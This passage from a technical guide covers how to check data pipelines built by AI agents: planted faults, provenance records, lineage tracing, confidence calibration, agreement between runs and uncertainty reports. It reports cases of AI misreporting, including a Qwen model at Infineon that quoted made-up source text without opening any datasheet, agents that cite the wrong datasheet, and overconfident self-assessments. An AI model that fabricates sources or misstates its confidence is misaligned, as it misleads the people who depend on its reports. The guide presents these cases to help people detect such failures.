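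A corrected pipeline for the shop's four orders uses a left join and puts order 1003 under "No region". The correct report is North 170, South 80 and No region 200. Three sets of tests could check this output. The first checks that every region is filled in and appears once, the second checks that the total is 450, and the third checks that the whole report matches the expected one.

| Planted fault | Report | Region tests | Total | Whole report |
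| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner join instead of left join | North 170, South 80 | Pass | Fails | Fails |
| Average instead of sum | North 85, South 80, No region 200 | Pass | Fails | Fails |
| Orders without a region go to the South | North 170, South 280 | Pass | Passes | Fails |
| Filter for cancelled orders removed | Unchanged | Pass | Passes | Passes |
| Sort before the sum removed | Unchanged | Pass | Passes | Passes |

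Removing the sort can't change any sum, so no test could catch it, and it should not count. Of the other four faults, the region tests catch none, the check on the total catches two, and the whole-report comparison catches three. The region tests resemble those agents often write, and they would all pass on a report missing nearly half the revenue.

The tests miss the missing filter because the test data contains no cancelled order. Adding one for 30 from a customer in the North would raise the faulty total to 480, and both the check on the total and the comparison of the whole report would fail. An undetected fault can therefore reveal a gap in the test data as well as in the tests, as *Dialect-Agnostic SQL Parsing via LLM-Based Segmentation* (2026) points out for SQL. Researchers proposed the method for SQL queries in 2006, but few people have adopted it.

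The score depends on the choice of faults. Kiele (2026), in *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing*, notes that tools which change code by fixed rules often produce trivial or redundant faults. Kiele instead shows a model the existing tests and asks for a fault that passes them, which finds gaps with less computation than asking without the tests. For a pipeline, the faults should resemble the failures that matter, such as dropping a column from a join key, skipping the last page of a download, leaving out a unit conversion or loading a batch twice. Each fault needs its own copy of the code so the changes don't interfere with one another.

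One should also run the tests on the unbroken pipeline, because tests that reject everything would get a perfect score. A perfect score on a few faults is also weak evidence, since tests that catch all 20 randomly selected faults could still miss up to about 14% of faults of the same kinds.

Planted faults measure whether the tests detect a change from the pipeline's current behavior. If a shop counts revenue after refunds, but both the pipeline and the expected report fail to subtract them, the tests could catch every planted fault while the report stays wrong.

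## Provenance records

A provenance record lists the sources, rows and code that produced a result. Even a pipeline with good tests will sometimes produce a figure that somebody disputes, and finding any mistake then depends largely on what the pipeline saved while it ran.

### What the record has to hold

The shop's first report listed sales of 170 for the North and 80 for the South, but the shop had sold goods for 450. Someone looking for the missing 200 would want five entries in the record.

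| Entry | In the shop's record | What it settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source and version | The orders file, with a fingerprint of its contents | Whether the pipeline read the file the shop has now |
| Time of reading | Customers at midnight, orders at 06:00 | Whether later changes could be missing |
| Code version | The identifier of the saved version in git | Which join and which filters ran |
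| Row identifiers | North: 1001 and 1004. South: 1002 | Which orders make up each figure |
| Dropped rows, with reasons | 1003: no match in the join, `customer_id` is null | Where the missing 200 went |

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file gives a different code. The file's name isn't enough to identify what the pipeline read, because many sources overwrite the same file every night. The time each file was read matters most when a pipeline has several sources. In the table, anyone who signed up and ordered between midnight and six is in the orders file but not in the customers file, so an inner join will drop that order.

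The source and code versions also let someone repeat the run. If a later run gives a different figure for the same month, they can restore the old file or the old code, one at a time, to see which change caused it.

### Lineage between tables and provenance of rows

Most tools marketed for lineage record which tables feed which other tables. OpenLineage is an open standard for such records. According to its *Understanding and Using Facets*, a record can hold the version of each dataset, the location and git version of the code, the SQL, the owner, and counts of rows and nulls. A record can also link columns, and OpenLineage's *column lineage facet* separates direct influence, where the code computes one column from another, from indirect influence, where the code uses a column only to filter or sort rows.

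The standard entries don't include row identifiers or reasons for dropped rows, though a team can define its own entries. In the shop, a table-level record would show that four orders went into the join and three rows came out, but not which order was lost.

Table lineage is still the right tool for finding what else a known fault has affected. Once somebody knows that the joined orders are faulty, they can use it to find the regional report, commission table and forecast that depend on them. It can also show that a table contains estimates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a small pipeline that sends an OpenLineage event at the start and end of each of its four stages. The graph drawn from these events shows that the clean table came from the raw one through a step that fills in missing values, so a later user can see that six of the values were never observed.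 Identifying those six requires row-level or cell-level records.

*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) compares several definitions of row provenance that database researchers use. The simplest, lineage, is the set of input rows that contributed to an output row. Why-provenance lists separately each combination of input rows that produces the output row, and how-provenance also records how many times each row was used. Where-provenance records the cell that the code copied a value from.

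The differences matter when a join multiplies rows. In the earlier example with two canceling errors, customer A had one order for 100 but two customer records, and the report gave 200 for the North. The simple set contains the order once and both customer records. Why-provenance contains two combinations, the order with the first record and the order with the second, which shows that the order was counted twice. Someone with only the simple set can still catch the error by adding up its orders, which total 100 rather than 200.

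### Tracing one figure

Cui and Widom, in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*, show how to generate the query that traces a total from the query that computed it. It keeps the same joins and filters, restricts them to the group in question, and returns the input rows instead of their sum. For the North's 170, the query is:

```sql
SELECT o.order_id, o.amount, c.customer_id
FROM orders o
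JOIN customers c ON o.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.region = 'North';
```

The query returns order 1001 for 120 and order 1004 for 50, both from customer C1. The same query for the South returns order 1002 for 80. These orders fully explain both figures, but the shop's total is still 200 too low.

Tracing a figure back to its source rows will never lead to order 1003, because the pipeline dropped it. Under Cui and Widom's definition, a row that fails a filter or finds no match in an inner join isn't in the lineage of any output row, because it contributed to none. Finding the missing order requires tracing every figure in the report, collecting the identifiers, and subtracting them from the identifiers in the source. This identifies order 1003 but not the step that removed it or the reason, so the pipeline should record both when it drops a row.

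The R package dtrackr (Challen, 2022) can record which rows a pipeline removes and why. In an example in the package's *Tracking data provenance*, several filters reduce a table of 150 flowers to 110. The package keeps the other 40 in a separate table, along with the stage that removed each one and the rule it broke.

Counts per rule can't replace such a list, because one record can break several rules. In another of the package's examples, four rules matched flowers of one species 31 times but removed only 17 flowers. The tracking functions can also change the result. The ordinary R filter drops a row if a missing value makes the condition impossible to evaluate, while the package's exclusion function keeps it by default.

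Storing provenance for every value takes space and time. *Supporting Better Insights of Data Science Pipelines with Fine-grained Provenance* (2023) measured both for three pandas pipelines. The records came to 20 MB, 71 MB and 1.04 GB, and capturing them took 1.8, 1.4 and 28 seconds. For most pipelines, it takes less space and time to keep the input files and the code version and run the tracing query only when somebody disputes a figure. This works only if the code gives the same result every time, so a pipeline that calls a language model or a live service whose answers change must also save those answers. Cui and Widom point out that the original source may be unavailable or no longer consistent with the warehouse, so relying on it instead of a saved copy is risky.

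### Whether agents can follow the trail

A company might also want an agent to do the tracing. Kwok, Lin and Luo (2026), in *DataTrace*, tested this by planting one fault in a working pipeline, showing the agent a symptom and asking which object caused it. In their example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and no test fails. A date error in the exchange-rate table makes it supply the previous day's rates. The error passes through the payments and revenue tables to the dashboard, and an entry in the issue tracker wrongly lists the dashboard's query as the cause.

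The agents could trace lineage, sample rows, run SQL and read incident reports. Seven commercial models ran each of 64 tasks twice and found the cause 48% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at 69%, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 63%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 20%. All seven had trouble with planted nulls and renamed columns. Accuracy fell toward zero when the cause was five steps from the symptom, though few tasks were that deep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released stronger models.

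Some of the correct diagnoses were lucky. In 75 of the 431, the agent had inspected less than half of the objects on the path from cause to symptom. All 75 involved a visible failure, where the error text could reveal the cause. In the 105 correct diagnoses of silent errors, the agent had always inspected at least half of the path.

Agents did not always read the records available to them. In one case, GPT-5 recognized the type of fault but blamed the wrong table. It had not opened an incident report that described the missing link.

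### Who writes the record

An agent can state where its numbers came from, but the statement may be wrong in the same way as the numbers. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent records, distinguishes records that the surrounding software produces as it runs, links that a person or a model infers afterwards, and declarations by the agent. It rates declarations as the weakest of the three.

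*Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) tested how well models identify the sources of their own answers. Each model named the sentences in a document that supported its answer, then answered the same question again given only those sentences. The answer was the same in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o-mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models working on text, and newer ones probably do better on tables, but an audit needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's own account of what it used.

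For SQL, such a record is easy to get. The system in *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026) puts a parser between the agent and the database to extract every table and column from the queries that run. The agent doesn't declare its sources, so it can't leave one out. The demonstration covered only nine exchanges. A parser of this kind also doesn't identify rows or track what pandas code does after the query.

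The record also needs protection from later changes. Wang and colleagues found no mention of signing or other safeguards against such changes in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed. A coding agent that can write to the log's folder can overwrite the log while tidying up, so the log should be stored where the agent cannot write.

### When the answer is right but nobody read the source

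Records of an agent's actions can expose a failure that no comparison of values will find. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) describes such a failure at the chipmaker Infineon, where agents extract figures such as supply voltages from the datasheets of electronic components. An open Qwen model gave the right values without opening a datasheet. A setting meant to force well-formed answers had blocked the model from calling any tool, and it made up the source text it quoted. The values passed a check, but a person noticed the problem in the log of tool calls.

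A pipeline script may have last month's exchange rate typed into the code instead of reading it from a file. Its output may match the expected table today but be wrong after the next update, and only a record of which files the script opened would show that it never read the rate.

Ye and Lin then wrote two rules that use only the log. One flags a run in which the agent never opened a part of the datasheet. The other flags a run in which the agent opened it but never used text search or table extraction, the tools an agent would use for a second look. Ye and Lin tested the rules by planting failures in 50 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6, two runs for each of 25 facts.

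| | Flagged by comparing values | Flagged by the rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 runs without the tools for opening sections | 0 | 25 |
| 25 runs without the search and table tools | 0 | 25 |
| 207 ordinary runs with correct values | 0 | 0 |

The experiment's design determined both results for the planted failures. Ye and Lin removed exactly the tools whose absence the rules detect, so the rules had to fire. They also set each answer to a value already known to pass, so comparing values could not reveal the failures. They acknowledge that the design guaranteed the rules' perfect score and that they have not measured how well the rules detect other failures.

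The rules raised no false alarms in the 207 runs, but the runs repeat the same 25 facts, so the true rate of false alarms could still be around 11% per fact. Every ordinary run had used the search or table tools, about five times on average, which means the rules fire only when something has gone badly wrong. The runs used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3.6-27B, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

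In a further experiment, the researchers left all the tools working but had them return the datasheet of a different component, a motor driver. In 50 runs, Claude and GPT-5.1 mostly declined to answer, but six times they reported a value from the wrong datasheet. One answer about a light sensor's operating temperature was a row copied from the motor driver's table. These runs still satisfied both rules, since the agents had opened and searched a document. A fingerprint of the document the tools returned should have exposed the switch. Looking up the quoted text should have exposed it too, because none of the 11 quotations that the agents saved in this experiment appeared in the correct datasheet.

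A check that searches the source for each extracted value has to raise a flag when it finds nothing. In three audited runs of Infineon's live service, 17 of 84 extracted values could not be found in their source. The software flagged none of them because it raised a flag only if the search itself crashed. The logs covered few live jobs. Only 14 of those jobs were of a kind that the service's rules could flag, and no rule fired on any of them.

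### Errors that a complete record leaves in place

Comparing a provenance record with what it should contain can expose a fault. The Fail Loudly runtime makes this kind of comparison before each operation, but a person can also make it months later.

| Fault | Entry that exposes it |
| --- | --- |
| The job loaded May's price file in June | Source version and time of reading |
| One of two regional files never arrived | List of sources |
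| The code read a test copy of the customers table | Location of the source |
| The step that removes duplicates didn't run | Log of steps |
| The join dropped an order | List of dropped rows |
| The code counts cancelled orders as revenue | None |

In the last case, the pipeline read the right files at the right time, ran the intended version of the code and lost no rows. Every entry in the provenance record is accurate, but the revenue figure is still wrong. Wang and colleagues explain in their survey that a link from source to result establishes where the content came from, but not whether the transformation was correct. The reasons recorded for dropping rows have the same limitation. If the code wrongly treats every order under $10 as a test order, the record will list "test order" as the reason for dropping each one.

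Row provenance makes such a mistake easier for a person to find. The mean of 150 in the earlier example doesn't look wrong on its own, but the trace would show the null beside the two amounts, and somebody who knows that this customer bought nothing would spot the error.

### Anthropic's account of its own analytics agents

In *How Anthropic enables self-service data analytics with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) reports that Claude handles 95% of employees' business analytics questions about the company's data warehouse, with an overall accuracy of about 95%. Anthropic published these figures about its own product on its own website, and it wrote the tests. The agents also answer questions from existing tables, which is a narrower job than building a pipeline.

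The accuracy depends heavily on written guidance that Anthropic calls skills, which are text files specifying which table to use for a concept, what one row represents, which filters always apply and which mistakes to avoid. Claude answered at most 21% of the company's test questions correctly without skills and consistently more than 95% with them. Giving the agent thousands of old queries to search instead changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, even though those queries contained the needed answer for about 80% of the questions it got wrong. Like the unopened incident report in the *DataTrace* study, this result suggests that records help an agent little until somebody organizes them.

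The guidance also goes out of date. Accuracy on the tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the guidance wasn't updated as the tables changed. Anthropic now keeps the guidance beside the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't also update the guidance. About 90% of table changes now include a guidance update. The company also stores the guidance version, code version and model with the result of every test run, so it can see which change came before a drop in accuracy. Any pipeline that uses an agent at run time needs those entries in its provenance record too.

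Each answer ends with a footer that gives three facts about its origin:

- the source tier, which is the company's set of approved metric definitions, a curated table or a raw table;
- the freshness of the data;
- the owner of the table or definition.

The published footer template also includes a confidence level and whether a reviewer has checked the answer. Anthropic says the footer helps the reader judge how far to trust an answer but doesn't make the answer more correct. For example, an answer from a raw table of unknown age needs checking before anyone forwards it.

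That is useful, but the footer contains little provenance information. It has no row identifiers and no list of dropped rows, so the shop's report could have a footer showing an approved source, yesterday's date and the finance team's name and still be 200 short. The template defines freshness as the latest date in the data, which stays current if one store's file is missing but the others arrived. The template also tells the agent to write the footer itself, so the footer is only the agent's declaration unless other software fills in the fields.

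Anthropic says it has no robust solution for plausible but wrong answers that people use without objection. Besides the footer, it requires a person to approve anything meant for the company's leadership, and it compares each area's main figures with an approved dashboard every day. It also tracks how often users correct the agent, but that measure misses errors that nobody objects to.

Adversarial review is the measure with a reported effect on accuracy. A second agent challenges the assumptions behind an answer before the user sees it. In Anthropic's tests, this raised accuracy by 6%, used 32% more tokens (the units of text that determine what a model costs to use) and made answers take 72% longer. If accuracy with the review is about 95%, it would have been about 89% without it, so the review would have removed roughly half of the wrong answers. Using a cheaper model as the reviewer lost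 most of the accuracy gain and saved almost no time.

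## Uncertainty reports and agreement between runs

The footer on Anthropic's analytics answers includes a confidence level, which is one of three ways to report an agent's uncertainty. For the shop's report, the agent could say it is 95% sure of the figures, or it could list its assumptions, such as leaving out orders that have no customer. Somebody could also run the agent five times and report that every run gave a total of 250. All three could accompany the same wrong report, but only the list of assumptions would lead the manager to the missing order.

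### Confidence figures

An agent's confidence figures are calibrated if they match how often it is right over many outputs, so that about 80% of the tables it rates at 80% are right. Calibrated figures help people choose which tables to check only if wrong tables also get lower figures than right ones. An agent that is right 90% of the time and always states 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help with this choice because they are the same for every table.

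Agents have done badly on both counts. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 software tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. An agent built on the same model then reviewed each finished fix and estimated how likely it was to be correct.

| Model | Fixes that were correct | Average confidence | Chance that a correct fix got a higher figure than a wrong one |
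| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 55% |

Random figures would score 50% in the last column, so these were little better than guesses. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

Faulty tests probably explain part of the gap between the first two columns. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests reject correct fixes. But even if the tests had wrongly rejected correct solutions to all of those tasks, the true success rates would be about 65%, 52% and 57%, still below the stated confidence.

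When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs before estimating its confidence, its overconfidence fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. With GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell by about the same amount for correct and wrong fixes, so the new estimates were no better for choosing which fixes to check. With the other two models, confidence fell more for wrong fixes, but 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference.

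Results for data analysis are similar. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no research question to answer on a scale from 0 to 100. They ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as extra irrelevant columns. A supervising agent then read an analysis and predicted how many of 100 repeats would give a higher score. The correlation between its predictions and the actual results was 0.34, where 1 would be perfect. It fell to 0.18 when the researchers shuffled the data so that no real relationship remained.

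Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, on longer tasks, agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites a study in which, for database queries, rescaling the probabilities the model assigned to its output worked better than asking it to check itself.

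A poorly calibrated confidence score can still help rank tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that its agents' scores were useful for ranking but needed rescaling against real outcomes before they could serve as probabilities. A company that records which tables turn out wrong can do this rescaling itself. If 30% of the tables labeled "95% sure" were wrong, readers can treat that label as 70%.

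### What agreement between runs rules out

If five runs produce the same table, a random slip in one of them is unlikely to explain the result, but the agent could still be making the same mistake every time. *Confident and Wrong*, a study by Aman Mehta of Snowflake, measured how often coding agents fail this way. Four models each attempted 50 software repairs five times, and a repair, called a patch, counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

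Mehta defines a silent semantic failure as a task where all five runs submitted a patch and none passed. The silent semantic failure rate is the share of a model's failed runs that come from such tasks:

rate = (5 × number of such tasks) / (all failed runs)

GPT-5 had 19 such tasks, which account for 95 of its 139 failed runs, or 68%.

| Model | Runs that passed | Tasks with five wrong patches, of 50 | Silent semantic failure rate | Same failures, as a share of all runs |
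| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 18% | 33 | 80% | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 | 68% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 | 40% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 | 16% | 8% |

Gemini's rate is low partly because it often failed visibly. It submitted a patch in only 70% of its runs, and on one task it repeated the same search commands until it ran out of steps. GPT-5 submitted a patch every time, so all 139 of its failures looked like finished work. For 44 of them, another run of the same task passed, so repeating the task could have produced a correct patch to compare with. For the other 95, all five runs of the task failed.

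In one task, for example, a Python library for astronomy was silently converting a certain kind of data, and the right fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude instead kept the conversion and added a warning that the behavior would change in the future. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

Runs that produced wrong patches for the same task probably shared an idea, but they didn't write the same code, so Mehta's description of the patches as nearly identical is too strong. On a scale where 1 means identical, the text of these patches overlapped by 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for patches from different tasks. Some of that gap is expected, because two attempts at the same repair will naturally edit the same files. A measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.80 to 0.91, compared with 0.48 to 0.57 for unrelated patches.

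A harder comparison is with each model's patches on all 50 tasks, right and wrong together.

| Model | Overlap between runs, silent failures | Overlap between runs, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.39 | 0.42 |

If the two columns use the same measure, as they appear to, wrong patches were about as similar to one another as patches in general, so a reader could not have identified the failed tasks from the similarity of the five patches alone.

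### How much weight to give agreement

Disagreement between runs is stronger evidence of a problem than agreement is of a correct result. If two runs on the same data give different totals, at least one of them is wrong, or the request has more than one reading. Runs that give the same total may both have used the same faulty join.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 tables, 900 of them right, and somebody runs each job four more times. The extra runs all match the first for 95% of the right tables, but also for 70% of the wrong ones, because most mistakes repeat. The runs then agree on 925 tables, and 855 of those (92%) are right. They disagree on the other 75, and 45 of those (60%) are right. Since 90% of all the tables are right, agreement raises the chance that a table is right by only two percentage points, while disagreement lowers it by 30. These figures are invented, and the result depends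 mostly on the 70%, which nobody seems to have measured for pipelines.

Using a different model for the second run helps to some extent. In *Confident and Wrong*, 16 tasks caused a silent failure in only one of the four models, so a second model might have exposed the problem. But seven tasks caused silent failures in at least three models. Models can also agree on wrong predictions of success. When Kaddour and colleagues asked their three models to predict the outcome before any work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

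The number of runs matters too. In the study by Rewolinski and colleagues, the verdict on most datasets settled within five runs, but the three least clear datasets needed far more. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that independent runs often reached opposite conclusions about whether the data supported a hypothesis, which a single run would not have shown.

Rewolinski and colleagues also ran the agent on shuffled data to test for answers that are stable but wrong. On a question about class sizes, the agent leaned toward "yes" with the real data, but those answers overlapped too much with its answers on shuffled data to count as support. The equivalent for a pipeline is a snapshot test, which can show that a result is wrong even when every run agrees.

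### Two limits of the software study

Mehta's tasks were software repairs, not pipelines. Agreement is easier to measure for pipelines, because one can run all five on the same data and compare the output tables exactly, without judging whether two pieces of code do the same thing. The study can't show how often wrong pipelines agree.

The tests that decided whether a patch was correct are also unreliable. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's tasks that an OpenAI model often failed. Engineers found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests checked for code details that the task description didn't require, so they rejected many correct solutions.

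This problem affects silent semantic failures more than any other figure in the study, since a faulty test that rejects every correct patch produces this pattern. All four models failed eight of the 50 tasks on every run. If the tests for all eight were faulty, excluding them would lower GPT-5's rate from 68% to about 56%. The audit covered only tasks that a model often failed, so its 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark.

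### Whether agents state their assumptions

Mehta also tried two prompts meant to prevent misreadings. One told the agent to write down its understanding of the bug and its plan before editing code, and the other told it to write a failing test first. Neither clearly affected the pass rate.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 65.2% | 44.4% |
| State your understanding first | 64.8% | 46.0% |
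| Write a failing test first | Not tested | 44.0% |

Writing down a misreading doesn't make an agent correct it. An assumption list is mainly meant to help a person spot such mistakes, but the study did not test whether someone reading the agent's statement would have done so.

An agent can list only the choices it recognizes as choices. In *Ambig-DS*, Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognize them. They took tasks in which an agent must build a model to predict one column of a table, and removed the information about which column. In a task about bicycle rentals, for example, they renamed the column `count` to `val_1` and added a made-up column `val_2` with the same spread of values. They then asked for a prediction of "value", with nothing in the data to show which column they meant.

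| Agent's model | Predicted the wrong thing | Clearly noted the problem while working | Named its choice in the answer | Invited a correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 64% | 75% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 47% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 2% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63% | 30% | 65% | 4% |

The first column is weak evidence of ability, because anyone guessing between two columns would be wrong about half the time. The last two columns are more informative. Four of the five agents named their choice in at least half of their answers, but almost never presented it as something the user might want to change. "The model predicts `val_1`" is accurate, but a reader who doesn't know about `val_2` has no reason to question it. Sometimes an agent chose neither column. Gemini 3 Flash apparently recognized the bicycle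 data, decided that the two columns were casual and registered riders, and predicted their sum.

In a second set of 61 tasks, the researchers removed the rule for scoring the predictions. No agent clearly noted while working that the rule was missing, and none invited a correction. A missing scoring rule doesn't leave an odd pair of columns in the data for an agent to notice. A request for revenue "last quarter" is more like this case.

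### When agents ask

Stoisser and colleagues also let the agents ask one question before starting, and another model answered it truthfully. Agents then predicted the right column in 71–96% of the tasks, up from 26–55%. But they had trouble knowing when to ask. When the prompt simply allowed a question, they asked in 79–100% of the unclear tasks and in 33–100% of the clear ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in every task, clear or unclear, so its questions didn't indicate which tasks were unclear. Most of its questions on clear tasks in the first set were about style.

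A stricter prompt told agents to ask only if they couldn't work out the answer from the task and the data, and warned of a penalty for unnecessary questions.

| Agent's model | Asked, column unclear | Asked, same tasks made clear | Asked, scoring rule unclear | Asked, same tasks made clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 2% | 16% | 5% |
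| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 2% | 5% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 51% | 8% | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

The researchers conclude that agents can't reliably tell when to ask. That is fair for four of the five agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro came close, asking about most of the unclear tasks and none of the clear ones. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. The tasks are also artificial, because each was missing exactly one piece of information and somebody was always available to supply it.

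### Caveats about the data

Assumptions about data can be wrong even when the request is clear. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, use the term "silent assumption failure" for output that looks correct but rests on an earlier wrong assumption. Their example is a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 stock index, with all of a day's company tickers in one comma-separated cell. Code that reads only the first ticker in each cell would produce a normal-looking table that follows one company instead of the whole index.

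Their benchmark has ten groups of data preparation tasks with known hazards, such as missing sources or unconverted units. It scores the values in the output separately from the caveats, so an agent that gets the numbers right but doesn't mention a hazard loses marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the hazards that counted toward its score. When the researchers added a planning step before the work and a checking step after it, the figure rose to 90%. For hazards that the prompt hadn't named, it rose from 57% to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% without the extra steps.

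Haiku's overall score also improved, from 0.71 to 0.90. Most of the gain came from the planning step and from accepting answers that Haiku had wrapped in the wrong format. Checking and retrying afterwards accounted for only about 6% of the gain. This suggests that it's better to ask an agent for its assumptions before it writes the code. The extra steps didn't help two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

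Whether agents mentioned a hazard depended heavily on its type. Sonnet mentioned unit conversions in all 19 cases, and Haiku in 18 of 19. When a dataset's documentation described a different format from the actual file, Sonnet mentioned the mismatch in 1 of 19 cases and Haiku in none of 18. A reader who sees careful notes on units might assume that the agent was equally careful about everything else.

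These rates cover only real hazards, and the scoring program detected caveats by keyword. An agent that warned about every possible hazard in every task would score 100%, but its warnings would be useless.

### Whether a report is worth reading

Judging an agent's uncertainty reports requires two rates: the share of wrong outputs it flags and the share of right outputs it flags. If an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and flags 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the right ones, these rates are 60% and 10%.

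| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 | 4.7% |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 10% |

Most flags are false alarms, but they still help a reader find errors. Two in five flagged outputs are wrong, compared with one in ten outputs overall. If the agent had flagged 150 outputs at random, about 10% of both the flagged and unflagged outputs would be wrong, and the flags would not help a reader decide which outputs to check.

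Judging a flag requires knowing both the share of flagged outputs that are wrong and the share of wrong outputs that it catches. In the earlier example with repeated runs, 40% of the tables on which the runs disagreed were also wrong. But disagreement caught only 30 of the 100 wrong tables, half as many as the agent's flags catch here.

Whether a flag is worth acting on depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose checking an output costs $50, a wrong output that nobody catches costs $500, and a check always finds the error. An unchecked output costs an average of $200 if flagged (40% of $500) and about $24 if not, so the reader should check the flagged outputs and accept the rest. If a mistake costs $5,000, even an unflagged output carries an average loss of about $235, so the reader should check everything. If a mistake costs $100, checking even a flagged output isn't worth $50. With these error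 rates and a $50 check, the flag changes what a reader should do only when a mistake costs between $125 and about $1,060.

The same flag performs differently on easier or harder work.

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Flagged outputs that are wrong | Unflagged outputs that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 40% | 4.7% |
| 400 | 80% | 23% |

In the first row, a reader would see about 17 or more false alarms for each error and might soon stop reading the flags. In the last row, where the error rate is close to the silent failure rate that Yan and colleagues found for DS-STAR, almost a quarter of the unflagged outputs are wrong, so the absence of a flag gives little assurance.

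The agent in this example is better at flagging errors than some that have been measured. The 15% of outputs it flags contain 60% of the errors. In *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), the 20% of outputs with the lowest stated confidence contained 45% of the errors. The paper's own method of estimating confidence raised this to 50%. Of the 10% of outputs with the highest confidence, 98% were correct when ranked by the paper's method, compared with 90% for stated confidence and 87% for agreement among ten samples.

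To measure these rates for its own agent, a company has to check some unflagged outputs as well as flagged ones, or it won't know how many errors the flags miss. The sample can't be very small, because five errors in 100 unflagged outputs would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 11%.

### What a useful report contains

A useful uncertainty report gives the reader something to decide or check. It lists each choice the agent could have made differently, the alternative, and the effect on the result. The entries below use the shop's orders and some invented figures.

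| Entry of little use | More useful entry |
| --- | --- |
| Some orders may have missing data. | Order 1003, worth 200 of the 450 total, has no customer, so no region includes it. |
| Used standard dates for last quarter. | Took "last quarter" to mean July to September. The fiscal quarter, June to August, gives 12% less revenue. |
| Confidence: 95%. | Of the last 200 reports with this label that somebody checked, 18 were wrong. |
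| Five runs agreed. | Five runs gave the same total, but all used one model and an inner join. |

Code should calculate how much each assumption changes the result, because an agent that misjudges its own chance of success may also misjudge that effect. For the quarter, this means running the query twice with different dates. The report should list the assumptions with the largest effect first, and choices that don't change the result can stay in the provenance record.

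The report should also list the checks that ran and their results, such as "unmatched orders: 1, worth 200". Without that list, a reader can't tell whether a report with no warnings means that the agent found no problems or that it never checked the data.

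## What human reviewers catch

A list of assumptions or check results helps only if the person reading it can tell that something is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people do this. In the study, 36 people who knew Python each used a coding agent to do six small programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed.

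Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own inputs, question the agent and reopen the task description. Their work had to pass the checks before they could hand it in, but the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

### The refund that never came off the bill

In the billing task, the code had to calculate what each club member owed by adding approved charges, subtracting refunds, and ignoring cancelled charges. The defective code treated refunds as cancellations, so it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The three example tests below use invented amounts.

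| Test | Correct code | Defective code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a cancelled one of 20 | 50 | 50 |
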